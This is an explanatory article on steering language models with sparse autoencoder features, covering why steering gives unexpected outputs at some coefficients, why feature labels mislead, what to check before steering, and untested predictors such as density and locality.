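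The tennis result doesn't require anything unusual inside the model. Suppose steering adds 1.5 to the logit for tennis and 0.5 to the logit for soccer per unit of coefficient, and leaves baseball unchanged:

| Coefficient | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5.0** | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | **5.3** | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | **6.0** |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a steering effect that grows steadily with the coefficient can produce an unexpected answer before the intended one. Testing a feature at only one coefficient can therefore make it seem not to work when it does.

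Ronge and colleagues also found that labels were little help in choosing between similar features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee or cafés, and the researchers wrote ten terms to fit each label, such as "Urban roast bar" for the café feature. The features mostly didn't respond best to their own terms. One of the five, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone.

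The examples cover a few features in one model, so they don't show how often steering fails. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a problem if people want to rely on steering for safety. They recommend focusing less on what a feature represents and more on whether its effects on the output are predictable, much as regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects without fully understanding how it works.

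### What to check before steering

The SAE's weights can reveal some problems. If decoder directions vary in length, as in the Llama Scope SAE that Duan used, dividing each by its length makes coefficients comparable. The labels and logit lens lists of the feature's nearest neighbours are also worth reading. A small coefficient may be enough if the neighbours are about the same subject as the feature, but if they are about something else, that subject is the first side effect to look for.

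Recorded activations help set the coefficient, but the maximum can be misleading. Ronge and colleagues found features that reached 100 or more on the start-of-text marker, sometimes orders of magnitude above their values on ordinary tokens. A coefficient set as a multiple of that maximum would be far too large, so the maximum should come from ordinary tokens.

A single steered run can rule out features that hardly affect the next token. Arad and colleagues' output score and the change in confidence proposed by Wang and colleagues are both checks of this kind. The change in confidence shows only that the prediction changed, so a feature that makes the model incoherent could also score high.

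The remaining features still need a small test at several coefficients and on varied prompts. Some prompts should be unrelated to the target, since none of the predictors is accurate enough to rule out side effects.

### Density, breadth and locality as predictors

Of the three properties, only density has been tested directly as a predictor of how individual features steer. In Duan's experiments, it was nearly useless by itself, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.14 in the first table above. In the larger Llama dictionary, though, it correlated at 0.37 with one measure of collateral.

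Duan's test covers only part of the density range. It excluded features that fired almost never or almost always, and the average density in each sample was between 0.9% and 1.7%. The linear model also couldn't detect a peak at medium density. *Look Before You Steer* reports an "activation-frequency baseline", but this is the change in refusal rate at a coefficient of 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) steers with several frequently firing features together because they occur together in one language, but it doesn't compare them with sparse features.

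None of these studies tests vocabulary diversity or any other measure of breadth, meaning the range of inputs that activate a feature. Duan's predictors include how widely a feature's direct effect is spread over the vocabulary, but that describes the feature's output.

Locality also hasn't been tested on single features, because the comparisons with passage-trained SAEs changed the whole dictionary. Duan's experiment steered only at the last token, so it couldn't test whether forcing local features on at every token makes them steer badly. A study could test both properties on the same features by adding vocabulary diversity and the ratio of mean to maximum activation to Duan's predictors, and steering at every token.
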